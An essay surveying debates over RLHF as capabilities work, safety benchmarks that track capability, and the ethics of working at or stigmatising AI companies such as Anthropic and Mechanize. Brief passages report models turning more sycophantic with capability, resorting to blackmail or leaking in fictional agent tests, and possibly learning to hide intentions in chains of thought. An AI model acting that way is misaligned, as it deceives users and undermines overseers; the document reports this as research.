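Even a firm duty to avoid capabilities work is of little use unless people can tell which work counts. The longest argument about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Alignment researchers developed RLHF to get models to do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products.

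In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He said that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and he didn't claim that RLHF research is automatically good. But he thought that safety research contributed only a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thought that someone else would probably have developed RLHF. He believed that ChatGPT came from John Schulman's team at OpenAI, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have done this "or something else equally good" anyway.

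A critic in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that RLHF was mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well. He cited head-to-head comparisons between two OpenAI models, in which a newer model trained with full RLHF did modestly better than one trained without it. Commenters noted that the newer model might also have differed in other ways.

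The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so that $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful per dollar as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Christiano also estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Even one week is about fifty times the effect of the average researcher in the worked example, so the average can be a poor guide to the effect of a particular project.

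In the following weeks, commenters cited an analysts' report estimating that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, and the critic raised his estimate of its impact by half. Microsoft then released a chatbot that often behaved badly, and a commenter argued that it showed what companies got without RLHF. The example was suggestive, but the claim about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot was based on an outsider's guess.

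Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and had done harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters even when it is inevitable, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before the total can be called negative. His first point also weakens the case for taking a capabilities job because someone else would otherwise do it, since the person who takes the job may also change when and how the work gets done.

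In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely performance on safety benchmarks tracks general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capabilities score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale along which the models differ most. That scale captured about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety benchmark, and called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, pairs of general ability tests correlated at 67.5% on average.

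Around half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which tests whether people would like a model's answers, 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for a test of ethical knowledge. Two data sets used in research on supervising superhuman AI had correlations of 78% and 89%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, had a negative correlation, between −28% and −43%. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −67%. The result could also depend on the formula used. For example, one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 96% correlation with accuracy, and another had a 20% correlation.

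"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues blame it on company publicity, grant applications and the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and that higher capability doesn't make AI safer overall, because more capable models also know more about weapons.

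The result is useful but limited for someone deciding whether to take a job. A person whose "alignment" work consists of raising a model's MT-Bench score may be doing capabilities work under another name. But the correlations compare finished models, so they can't show how much a research project speeds up AI progress. A benchmark whose scores rise with scale may also still be a fair test of a technique if researchers hold the model constant.

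Later studies give mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scored models on their propensity for dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured general ability with LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark under its earlier name. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability mostly rank models similarly, while tests labelled as measuring refusal, safety detection or bias often disagree with others that have the same label. It doesn't treat this as a sign that the tests are bad, since safety may have many dimensions.

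*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores on this test correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 when measured by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but at 0.16 when measured only by how well the model recognised the safe records. More knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and restraint. The samples are small, and an apparent trade-off between two safety tests disappeared when Wang and colleagues increased the number of models from seven to eighteen.

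## Public criticism of people who join or found AI companies

People in the AI safety community judge whether a job is capabilities work by the employer and the job title, and when the person taking it is well known, some of them criticize the move publicly. These disputes are the most visible way the community enforces the norm, but they are a biased sample because they happen when someone prominent announces a move and someone else is angry enough to write about it. An engineer who goes from a university to OpenAI seldom prompts a discussion thread, and someone who turns down an offer because friends would disapprove never does. The known cases therefore can't show how often people are criticized for taking such jobs, or how many are deterred by the prospect. They are better evidence of what critics object to and how the criticism harms the person who receives it.

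### Mechanize and Epoch AI

*Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published on 17 April 2025, introduced a start-up that aimed to automate the whole economy. Its three founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI and forecasts their effects. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces in which an AI agent practises a job, along with tests that score its performance. This was capabilities work on any reading of the term, since developers could use these simulations to teach a model the job's skills through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards behaviour that scores well. The founders put the market at the total of all wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide, and said they wanted to realise this potential "as soon as possible". Their first backers included the technology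 investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, answered Besiroglu's announcement of Mechanize on X with "How could you?" and called him a traitor, as Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025). Another user called it "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was gentler, saying he had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but was sad to see the new company, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*. He thought that automating most human labour would be a great prize for companies and a huge loss for most people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

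Besiroglu's published answers were about jobs. He told TechCrunch that wages could rise, because people would be worth more in roles that AI couldn't fill, and that people also live on rents, dividends and government welfare. He added that the company would start with white-collar work. These answers may have addressed Aguirre's point about labour, but not Elmore's complaint that the company made the world less safe.

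Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that a prominent member of the community had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" simply because he had co-founded an AI start-up. He still considered himself an effective altruist because he believed in using evidence, choosing problems by their scale, and giving moral weight to foreigners and animals. He thought slowing AI down had become a "sacred" cause that united many members more than those principles did, even though it rested on questionable empirical assumptions. He compared the reaction to a cult's, but later admitted that the word "cult" had produced more argument than understanding.

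One critic replied that they objected to Barnett allegedly using the results of work funded by AI safety donors to found a company that speeds up capabilities, not to the start-up itself. The critic first described the donors as people who wanted to slow AI down, but corrected this after another reader pointed out that they may only have wanted to understand capability trends in order to make AI safer. The correction weakens the charge, because a funder who wanted good measurements and got them has less reason to complain than one who wanted to slow AI down.

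Barnett denied the charge. He said that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and redirected it, and that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding. As far as he knew, the grant behind his old job had no condition about slowing AI. He said he and his partners did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, data sets or tools from their previous jobs. He also rejected the idea that an employee must share the views of a past employer's donors forever.

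His critics objected that the word "meaningfully" left him room to use some of the material, and that "for ever" overlooked obligations that last for a limited time. A commenter imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, gains skills and a reputation at its expense, and then goes straight to a logging company for a large pay-off. Many people would call that lawyer a sell-out without believing that the duty lasts for life. Governments often bar former officials from certain jobs for a period, partly because even the appearance of impropriety does damage. The commenter noted that the safety community can't impose a binding rule like this but is free to criticise. He also said he would probably acquit Barnett on the facts and thought "traitor" was a badly calibrated word.

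The most developed criticism, which did not depend on any particular data set, was that Mechanize was a "burning of the commons". A forecasting organisation benefits from hiring people who disagree about the risk, because they catch one another's errors, and researchers elsewhere benefit from sharing information with it freely. Both practices depend on trust that less worried colleagues won't use what they learn for profit. Once a few people have done so, funders will look more closely at what applicants believe, and honest sceptics will find it harder to get hired. This harm is real even if the founders broke no promise, though part of it comes from the reaction to them. If forecasting groups begin to screen out sceptics, they will lose the check on their errors that the critic wanted to protect.

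Defenders of the founders pointed to their past statements. Barnett had argued publicly and at length against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Two of the founders had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, himself an investor in Mechanize, that they thought AGI was decades away. The reply to Alexander's essay on deontological bars proposes that people break the rule only when they act against their own beliefs. By that standard, the founders didn't break it. Some critics accepted that the founders were sincere but still thought the company was harmful. One argued that Barnett was no longer just writing posts, and compared the distinction to letting philosophers argue that existence is bad while arresting serial killers.

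The founders in this case didn't share the fear behind the norm, so critics had to find other grounds for holding them to it. Some said the founders had a duty to their donors. Others said they had belonged to the community, or had at least worked at an organisation that advertised for money and staff on the community's forum. One commenter blamed Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch, more than Barnett, who had been an employee. Another suspected that these arguments were all a cover for a simpler objection, that the founders were on the wrong side about speeding up AI.

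Commenters took Elmore to be the person Barnett meant and argued over whether she was prominent. Some called PauseAI's activism fringe by the standards of effective altruism, while others cited her years as a community organiser at Harvard and a very influential forum post. A supporter thought she had only said what many people felt. One reader told Barnett that he judged Elmore for the remark, not Barnett. Several people disapproved of both the sanction and the company. When Barnett's own comment fell to a score of minus one, a reader who found his defence unpersuasive asked others not to vote it below zero, because people should be able to read it.

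Critics also targeted Epoch, which had lost staff but had not founded a company. Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere* cites TechCrunch's report that X users were "skewering" the non-profit along with the founder. Epoch had reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some forum users read as an endorsement. In February 2023, it had also asked forum readers for donations to cover its work until September 2025. One commenter asked whether Epoch should return unspent money if its outlook had changed since, as a progressive campaign group might if it moved to the centre. Another wondered whether 80,000 Hours would then owe refunds for its shift towards AI. Nobody in the exchange named a donor who had asked for money back.

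Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, joined the discussion, and his comments clarified the dispute but also made it worse. He had written that on balance he supported faster AI development and worried more about concentrated power than about a violent AI takeover. He said he had started Epoch to get better evidence about AI and its risks, that the evidence had made him more sceptical, and that his staff held a range of views. He also wrote on X that he "selfishly" wanted his older relatives to live long enough to benefit from AI. He said he would refuse to wait a century to cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would be dead by then, but would seriously consider it if waiting cut the risk a hundredfold.

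A forum user took these remarks as Sevilla's explanation for joining Mechanize, and withdrew the claim when Sevilla said he was staying at Epoch. Others criticised him for caring more about his relatives than about strangers, since effective altruists are supposed to count everyone equally. A defender replied that few effective altruists are completely impartial, and that nobody would have objected to Sevilla's love of his family if he had been more pessimistic about AI. This seems right, since people who campaign for a pause to protect their children don't usually have to defend their partiality. Sevilla had not changed jobs or built a model, so his critics were sanctioning him for an opinion.

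The criticism cost the founders little money. Marcus Abramovitch, an effective altruist who invested in the company, later reported that they had no trouble raising funds and that his investment had only displaced part of another investor's. During the first dispute, he had said he was less worried about economically useful AI than about the "geniuses in a data center" that the frontier companies hoped to build. Another reader later asked whether he still thought so, since the company turned out to be making reinforcement learning environments, which could help produce those geniuses.

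The argument resumed when Abramovitch became involved in a fund on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, that would start organisations working on AI and animals. The fund's announcement cited his early backing of Mechanize as evidence that he could spot talent. A commenter objected that Mechanize wanted to build AGI to replace human labour and denied that misalignment was a concern, so backing it shouldn't count towards anyone's safety record. The announcement's writer replied that most for-profit companies do good and that Besiroglu had pledged to give part of his income to charity. The writer also said that Mechanize mostly sold good coding environments to Anthropic, and that he leaned in favour of speeding Anthropic up, though people in the community disagreed about this. He called the idea that the founders had betrayed Epoch or its funders "quite fake" and thought Epoch had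 continued to do well. Abramovitch said that he had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in five months and would have given less without his investment in Mechanize.

By this account, one of the products that the founders' critics feared now goes to the frontier company where many of the critics' friends work. The founders kept some standing among people who direct funding in effective altruism, but the objection to the fund shows that others still hold the company against them. The outcry was out of proportion to the number of people involved. On the rough model used earlier, three average researchers would bring AGI forward by about ten hours. A successful supplier of training material to the leading companies could speed it up far more than that, as the dispute about ChatGPT suggests. But one commenter found it odd to treat a new start-up as a serious accelerator, since many start-ups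 with equally large stated ambitions fail. The hundreds of less famous people who joined OpenAI in those years drew no comparable criticism. The anger seems to have depended more on the founders' ties to the safety community than on the expected harm.

### Joe Carlsmith and Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith accepts the case for fearing AI and has written much of it. He joined Open Philanthropy at the beginning of 2019 and later led a team that investigated how soon transformative AI might arrive, how fast it would change the world and how badly it might go. His reports covered AI systems that seek power and AI systems that pretend to share their makers' aims. On 3 November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. The job involves shaping the model's conduct,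 not making it more capable, so only people who object to any work at a frontier company had grounds to object to it.

Carlsmith's recorded reading of the post lasts 32 minutes. People do not usually explain a change of employer at such length unless they expect disapproval, so the post is some evidence of the normative expectations that Bicchieri requires for a norm. Carlsmith also said that his choice might lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and that he wrote the post partly so they would know how far his endorsement went.

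Carlsmith thought that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't sure. Writing the document was a technical and philosophical problem suited to his background, and he wanted direct contact with an industry he had described from a distance. He anticipated the objection that the job would be nearly pointless because better instructions won't help much. If an AI system ever tries to take over, it will probably be disobeying its instructions rather than following badly written ones. Carlsmith gave this some weight but took the job anyway. He judged that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, but was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also argued that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, a particular person's work there might still be good, citing people he knew who do safety research at the company.

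In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith conceded most of the points a critic might raise. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future, and said that Anthropic might well play an important part in such a disaster. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of the companies try to build it. He also accepted that the safety community was already sending too many of its people to Anthropic and that colleagues and money might distort his views. He thought it might one day be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race alone, but doubted that it would do so against its commercial interests.

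To protect some of his independence, he negotiated the freedom to write about AI in general without Anthropic's permission, as long as he spoke only for himself. Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there, and he would tell its communications staff informally what he planned to write.

Greg Colbourn, who favours a global pause, was the harshest critic on the EA Forum. He said that Carlsmith's post read as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and quoted its concessions at length. He thought Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots" over a job that he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. He also complained that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and answers differently from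 Colbourn, and that he was inclined to agree with Carlsmith. Another commenter said that Carlsmith's thoughtfulness and altruism made him feel good about the move.

Carlsmith supported international restraint, so he and Colbourn disagreed mainly about where Carlsmith would be most useful. Colbourn's claim to know what Carlsmith believed deep down added nothing to his case. Colbourn made a better point about the missing comparison with other jobs Carlsmith might have taken. Carlsmith said openly that he was leaving it out, and a reader can't judge the decision without it.

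Forum readers preferred a more practical question from Michael Dickens, who asked under what conditions it would be a good idea for Anthropic to drop out. In an archived copy of the page, his comment had 62 points and Colbourn's opening charge had 4. Colbourn counted 16 votes of disagreement and 3 of agreement on his own comment, compared with 6 and 3 on Carlsmith's post. These counts are small and include only people who chose to vote, but they do not look like those of a community united against the move.

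A LessWrong user who repeated the question pointed to an answer from Holden Karnofsky, who had also joined Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said that a company should stop if its AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would want to know whether a pause would influence governments and competitors or just make them laugh. His answer leaves much to judgement at the time when commercial pressure would be strongest.

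The sharpest exchange on LessWrong was about the Anthropic shares that make up a large part of the company's pay to employees. A commenter asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting them. He argued that someone who helps decide whether a model is safe to train or release should not lose a fortune if the answer is no. He expected ambiguous evidence about danger rather than dishonest reports, and thought that even honourable people rationalise in that situation when money is at stake.

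Carlsmith agreed that this conflict of interest was real, but said the shares were worth too much to turn down casually. He wanted to give some of the money away and keep some for himself, including for security, his family and perhaps raising children. He planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his influence over safety decisions grew or his understanding of the risk changed. He also doubted that refusal would be a good general rule. If safety staff turned down shares while capabilities staff kept theirs, safety jobs would pay far less, and strong researchers who care about money as well as safety would go elsewhere. Anthropic could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same total in cash, but an employee can't arrange that alone.

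Another Anthropic employee said that his shares hardly affected his decisions, and that his friends, his status and his wish not to hurt people's feelings probably biased him more. A reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. A different employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. He said that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could thus direct $20 million to charity, and a later employee with the same amount could direct $5 million.

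Carlsmith thought that many effective altruists should be glad that Anthropic employees had taken shares, depending on what the employees donated and where. But such donations would extend the conflict of interest beyond the company, because charities expecting money from Anthropic shares, including those that work on AI safety, would also lose funding if the company stopped building models.

Carlsmith received some hostile comments in the dispute and spent a good deal of time answering them. One commenter also wanted him to press Anthropic to tell legislators his views on the danger. Another asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. He said that he had hesitated over the clause about public support, wanted to think it through, and might still sign. Requests like these draw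 on his standing in the community instead of reducing it, and they may influence what he does at Anthropic more than an accusation of bad faith would.

### An earlier complaint about OpenAI

In about 2022, some years before either case, an EA Forum user asked why he kept meeting capabilities researchers and AI salespeople at community events. He had understood that nearly everyone there considered capabilities work terrible, perhaps the worst thing a person could legally do. He complained about people doing ordinary work at OpenAI or its competitors, but exempted those who advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He named nobody, and his most specific example was an AI salesperson he had met that night, who more or less shrugged when he raised the ethics of the work.

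He wanted such people to lose standing, arguing that effective altruists would shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, so it made no sense to treat this work as normal. He thought the community's rule of charity, under which members are expected to assume good intentions, had kept him from raising the subject. Later in the thread he softened his demand. His own group of cryptocurrency investors pledged to give away everything they made above $2 million each, and he suggested that people in capabilities jobs make similarly firm promises before asking others to trust them.

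One reader answered that shunning safety-minded staff at OpenAI and DeepMind would be a huge error, because the companies would replace them with people who cared less. Another thought it would push capabilities researchers away from safety, since they greatly outnumbered the people who would shun them. A third resolved to tell capabilities researchers that their work was very harmful while staying cordial. Only one said he would not associate with people doing serious capabilities research. These replies fit Alexander's description of 2022 as a time when people were more likely to congratulate a friend on a capabilities job than to glare.

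Another defender of a charitable view had argued that capabilities work might be among the most harmful things a person could do directly, but also among the most valuable ways to learn skills for safety. Asked about this four years later, he said that the complainer had been significantly closer to the truth than he was. He added that the best position would have been to doubt whether anyone could separate alignment research from capabilities research clearly enough to know whom to ostracise.

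### From employees to the company

By the end of 2025, some critics were targeting Anthropic itself. A long post on the EA Forum argued that its leaders had broken or quietly dropped their commitments, and that employees should treat it as an ordinary company racing to build stronger models. The case centred on a promise that several people thought they had heard. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy, came away from talks with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. So did the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen and, according to the post, Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as ahead of its rivals.

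The post also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken proposed safety laws in Europe, California and New York, and of loosening its responsible scaling policy without saying so plainly. It questioned whether the trust that appoints some of the company's directors could restrain its managers. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would act as if alignment might prove very hard until it had good evidence otherwise, and the post complained that the company had never explained what would make it sound the alarm.

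Before the post appeared, some Anthropic employees had partly answered the first charge by describing holding back from the frontier as the company's strategy at the time, not a commitment. Carlsmith discussed several of the same complaints in a footnote before he started work there. He thought there was some evidence that early investors had got the impression of a promise, and said that a broken promise would be a reason to trust the company less. But because Anthropic had at times made real sacrifices to hold back, he believed that its reluctance had been sincere and had later given way to other considerations. He also thought it was bad that the company had used secret agreements to stop former employees from criticising it, though it had since dropped them.

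The distinction between a promise and a reluctance matters less than Carlsmith suggests to people who joined Anthropic or invested in it because they expected it to stay behind the frontier. They lost what they were counting on in either case. It is uncertain whether Amodei misled them or they heard more than he said, and private conversations recalled years later are poor evidence on that question.

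Criticism of the company is easier to verify than criticism of its staff, because readers can compare a published policy with its earlier version but can't check what Carlsmith knows deep down. The post still included questions for individual Anthropic employees about the circumstances in which they would regret having worked there on capabilities, and whether they could write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Carlsmith had already said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing in public as much as he wanted.

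## The dispute over shaming AI company staff

Most people in this dispute agree that capabilities work is harmful. They disagree about whether to treat the people who do it as wrongdoers, and whether that would slow the work or just antagonize people who might help from inside the companies.

### Miller's case for stigma

In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller described how stigma might work in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on the chance of AGI by 2043. He argued that forecasters think mainly about how hard AGI is to build and assume that money and talent will keep growing, when public disgust could cut off both. Mass unemployment, AI-made pornography or a spectacular act of violence might provoke that disgust. If people came to see AI researchers as they see arms dealers or white nationalists, the researchers would struggle to keep friends, find partners or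 rent a flat, and many would move to computer games, cybersecurity or cryptocurrency. Investors would avoid AI as some now avoid tobacco. Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable because they were used to admiration and had never needed a thick skin.

The essay took no position on whether this would be good, but by 2025 Miller was openly recommending it. When Soares urged people to state their fears about AI more bravely, Miller replied that they also had to "morally stigmatize" the people who lead, staff, fund and defend the industry. His main reason was credibility. He argued that ordinary people judge individuals rather than abstractions such as race dynamics, and that a parent who thought somebody was endangering their children would denounce that person. Someone who says the AI industry may kill everybody's children but stays on good terms with its engineers therefore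 doesn't sound sincere. He also thought the companies paid people so much that they ignored their own qualms. His criticism extended to safety staff, whose work he considered largely public relations. After a period of intense shame, he would offer staff a way back if they left, told the public what they had seen and joined the campaign.

Miller blamed the community's reluctance to shame AI company staff on friendship and a sense of kinship. Rationalists and effective altruists see AI researchers as clever, open to odd ideas and fond of systems, like themselves. The researchers may also be their housemates or old school friends.

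His mechanism depends on disapproval from the general public, of which LessWrong is a small part. Disapproval within the safety community mainly deters its own members, and the companies can recruit from everyone else. Wider disapproval would also deter the replacements. In the model used earlier, if this meant that others did only 30% of the missing work instead of 70%, 1,000 abstainers would delay the goal by about 14 months instead of five.

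One reader of the 2023 essay doubted that AI could be stopped as human cloning was, because the profits are far larger and the whole economy uses the computing power. Miller answered that behaviour genetics and intelligence research had also promised great benefits before stigma crippled them, and that a public that despised AI wouldn't believe in its benefits. But by Miller's own account, the people who stayed in those fields were disagreeable, brave and hard to embarrass. The same pressure might leave the AI industry with the researchers who care least what others think of them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* raised a similar concern about voluntary withdrawal.

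To work, shame also has to come from people whose opinion matters to the target. One LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic does three quarters as much harm per dollar spent as the average AI company. He thought its staff would stop if their own circle found the work shameful enough, but added that this circle unfortunately selects for people who believe they are doing the right thing.

### Pressure on the companies

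Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also relies on the companies' need for talent, but he wants the staff as allies. In autumn 2026 he called for more employees to object loudly, and sometimes to resign and speak in public, with journalists and outside experts adding to the pressure. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for little effort. Many employees want to do right, and companies are afraid that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He expects this pressure to matter more as AI speeds up and governments have less time to act.

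One of his examples is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. It would have let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and won it in a single court in Washington, and the order would have lapsed after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI safety. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state law. Wiblin was not satisfied, because the promised changes didn't seem to let states halt training themselves, which was the point he cared about most. He asked Anthropic's employees to tell the company that the bill was a bad one. It is unclear whether Anthropic made its concession because it was worried about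 its staff or about legislators and the press.

A smaller case shows more clearly what changed after public criticism. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, his series of short LessWrong posts, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not disclose whether they penalised models in training for what they wrote in their chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide bad intentions. He wanted the companies to "feel some heat". Anthropic then clarified its practice in the documentation for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Greenblatt thanked the company. He had named no employee, and his request required little of the company.

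Unlike Wiblin, Greenblatt doubts that ordinary employees can do much to influence high-stakes decisions by pressing their leaders, though he says evidence could change his mind. OpenAI's staff did force such a decision in 2023, but they did it to bring Altman back. Objecting can also be risky. Wiblin describes OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, who said the reasons they were given were weak and differed from person to person. The company later alleged a larger breach of trust without explaining it, and the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI was punishing dissent, but a colleague thinking of speaking up might well assume it was.

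### Companies, leaders and ordinary employees

Hardly anyone in these exchanges objects to harsh criticism of the companies, and most also accept it for the companies' leaders. They disagree about ordinary employees, and Greenblatt has given the clearest reason for treating them differently.

In a LessWrong discussion of social censure, one participant said he expected that treating people as morally reprehensible for something no widespread norm forbids would be unproductive. He didn't think there was a strong norm against hastening a technology that might annihilate humanity if the person doing so believes their own contribution makes things better. He did think there were strong norms against concealing that one is doing this and against understating the risk. He thought company leaders broke those norms unless they had been frank about their views, but that normal employees didn't. He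 left open whether imposing other social penalties on employees might be useful.

In Bicchieri's terms, the employees lack the normative expectations that would make them see condemnation as enforcement of a rule. A supporter of stigma replied that norms change partly because some people start enforcing them before society does. He imagined a businessman who announces that he will punish lying and won't work with liars, even where others tolerate it, and who might in time gather a network of trustworthy people. But the businessman has influence because the liars want his business, and an OpenAI engineer who wants nothing from LessWrong has much less reason to adjust.

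People also disagree about whether to condemn the person as well as the work. One of the first people to reply to Miller's 2025 comment accepted statements such as "The work you're doing is evil" but rejected "You're evil", arguing that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. He cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some local hooligans, and his wife, Berurya, tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. He was willing to call several named company heads and scientists evil, but he would say only that a rising young researcher at an AI company was doing evil work and might or might not be evil.

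Miller was not persuaded. He wrote that AI developers and safety experts had been talking for a decade and that well-meaning people had gone to work inside the companies, yet capabilities were pulling further ahead of safety. He thought it better to polarise people while there was still some leverage than to wait until it was too late. But the bad results of friendliness don't by themselves show that hostility would have done better.

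Greenblatt's remarks about Anthropic produced a similar split over how much character matters. He guessed that LessWrong readers are too pessimistic about Anthropic's leaders and that its employees are too optimistic about them. He was less sure about the readers, but thought they were at least too harsh about the leaders' intentions. One reader replied that intentions are overrated and that people should watch a company's willingness to take dangerous steps to gain power. He cited Anthropic's focus on automating AI research, and said he had come to trust Google DeepMind slightly more. Another reader thought better of Anthropic's leaders than of the Western public in several respects, including self-awareness and support for free speech, but didn't believe their integrity could withstand the incentives of a trillion-dollar industry, especially when staff can't discuss most of their work with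 outsiders.

Someone who attributes the behavior of AI company staff to their incentives can turn down a job at Anthropic without thinking badly of anyone who takes one. This view also makes shaming individuals seem less useful, since their replacements would face the same incentives.

### What condemnation does to insiders

The discussion under Miller's comment turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and to whether people who do monstrous things are monsters in the rest of their lives. One commenter quoted a description of Eichmann's careerism and hinted that it fitted AI company staff, then said outright that the comparison was a natural one to make. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust found the comparison abhorrent. He said that he was one of the people the stigma was supposed to deter,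 and that it did not make him want to talk to those who favoured it. He compared the tactic to PETA's campaigns for veganism, which he thought ineffective.

This is direct testimony that condemnation repelled an insider, but it comes from one person, who was writing just after an especially provocative comparison. He also said he still followed the forum because he was open to different opinions. Another participant replied that someone who believes the companies are endangering everybody can hardly avoid concluding that their staff are doing enormous harm. He respected employees who accepted that their mistakes could be historic, and wished this employee would accept it too.

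*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues more generally against hostile language. It says that people who repeatedly hear that another group wants to destroy them stop looking for bargains with it, which makes conflict more likely even if the speaker was honest. Its public example is about leaders. Yudkowsky had warned Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI executives would throw him away like used toilet paper if they could. The post expresses surprise that none of the most prominent replies asked whether saying this was helpful.

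Several readers thought the post ignored hostility that already exists on one side. If an AI company is endangering people who still treat it as a partner, telling them so may be the only way to get them to defend themselves. Another reader worried that people who judge every remark about hostility by its effect on the mood will end up withholding useful facts. Policymakers make plans that depend on AI company heads cooperating, so they need to know if two of those heads detest each other.

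The most practical disagreement in that thread was about harsh labels for researchers. A critic of such language argued that a researcher who is called a murderer may come to think of himself as a bad person and act like one, while people who might have talked him out of the job give up on him. His opponent said that if someone stopped building superintelligence and then felt free to do lesser wrongs, he would count that as a win. Neither had evidence about how researchers respond. A third reader offered to talk kindly with anyone doing or considering capabilities research, but admitted that he couldn't point to a record of success.

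Hostility may also leave outsiders with less information. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that he felt free to discuss his views, but that avoiding errors and breaches of confidentiality took far more effort than people imagine. He routinely ran his comments past several colleagues and often rewrote them. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for mistakes in its approach to safety, once asked readers there what Anthropic should do differently. He said they were welcome to answer that it should shut down, although he had heard that before. Staff who expect abuse have less reason to write such posts. Another Anthropic researcher complained that frustration with AI developers was making technical discussions tiring. He accepted that people who think the developers are harmful may condemn them, but suggested doing it on X, or at least away from the scientific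 threads. He wanted criticism to be less rude, though not necessarily less hostile. Greenblatt agreed that condemnation should be kept out of technical discussions.

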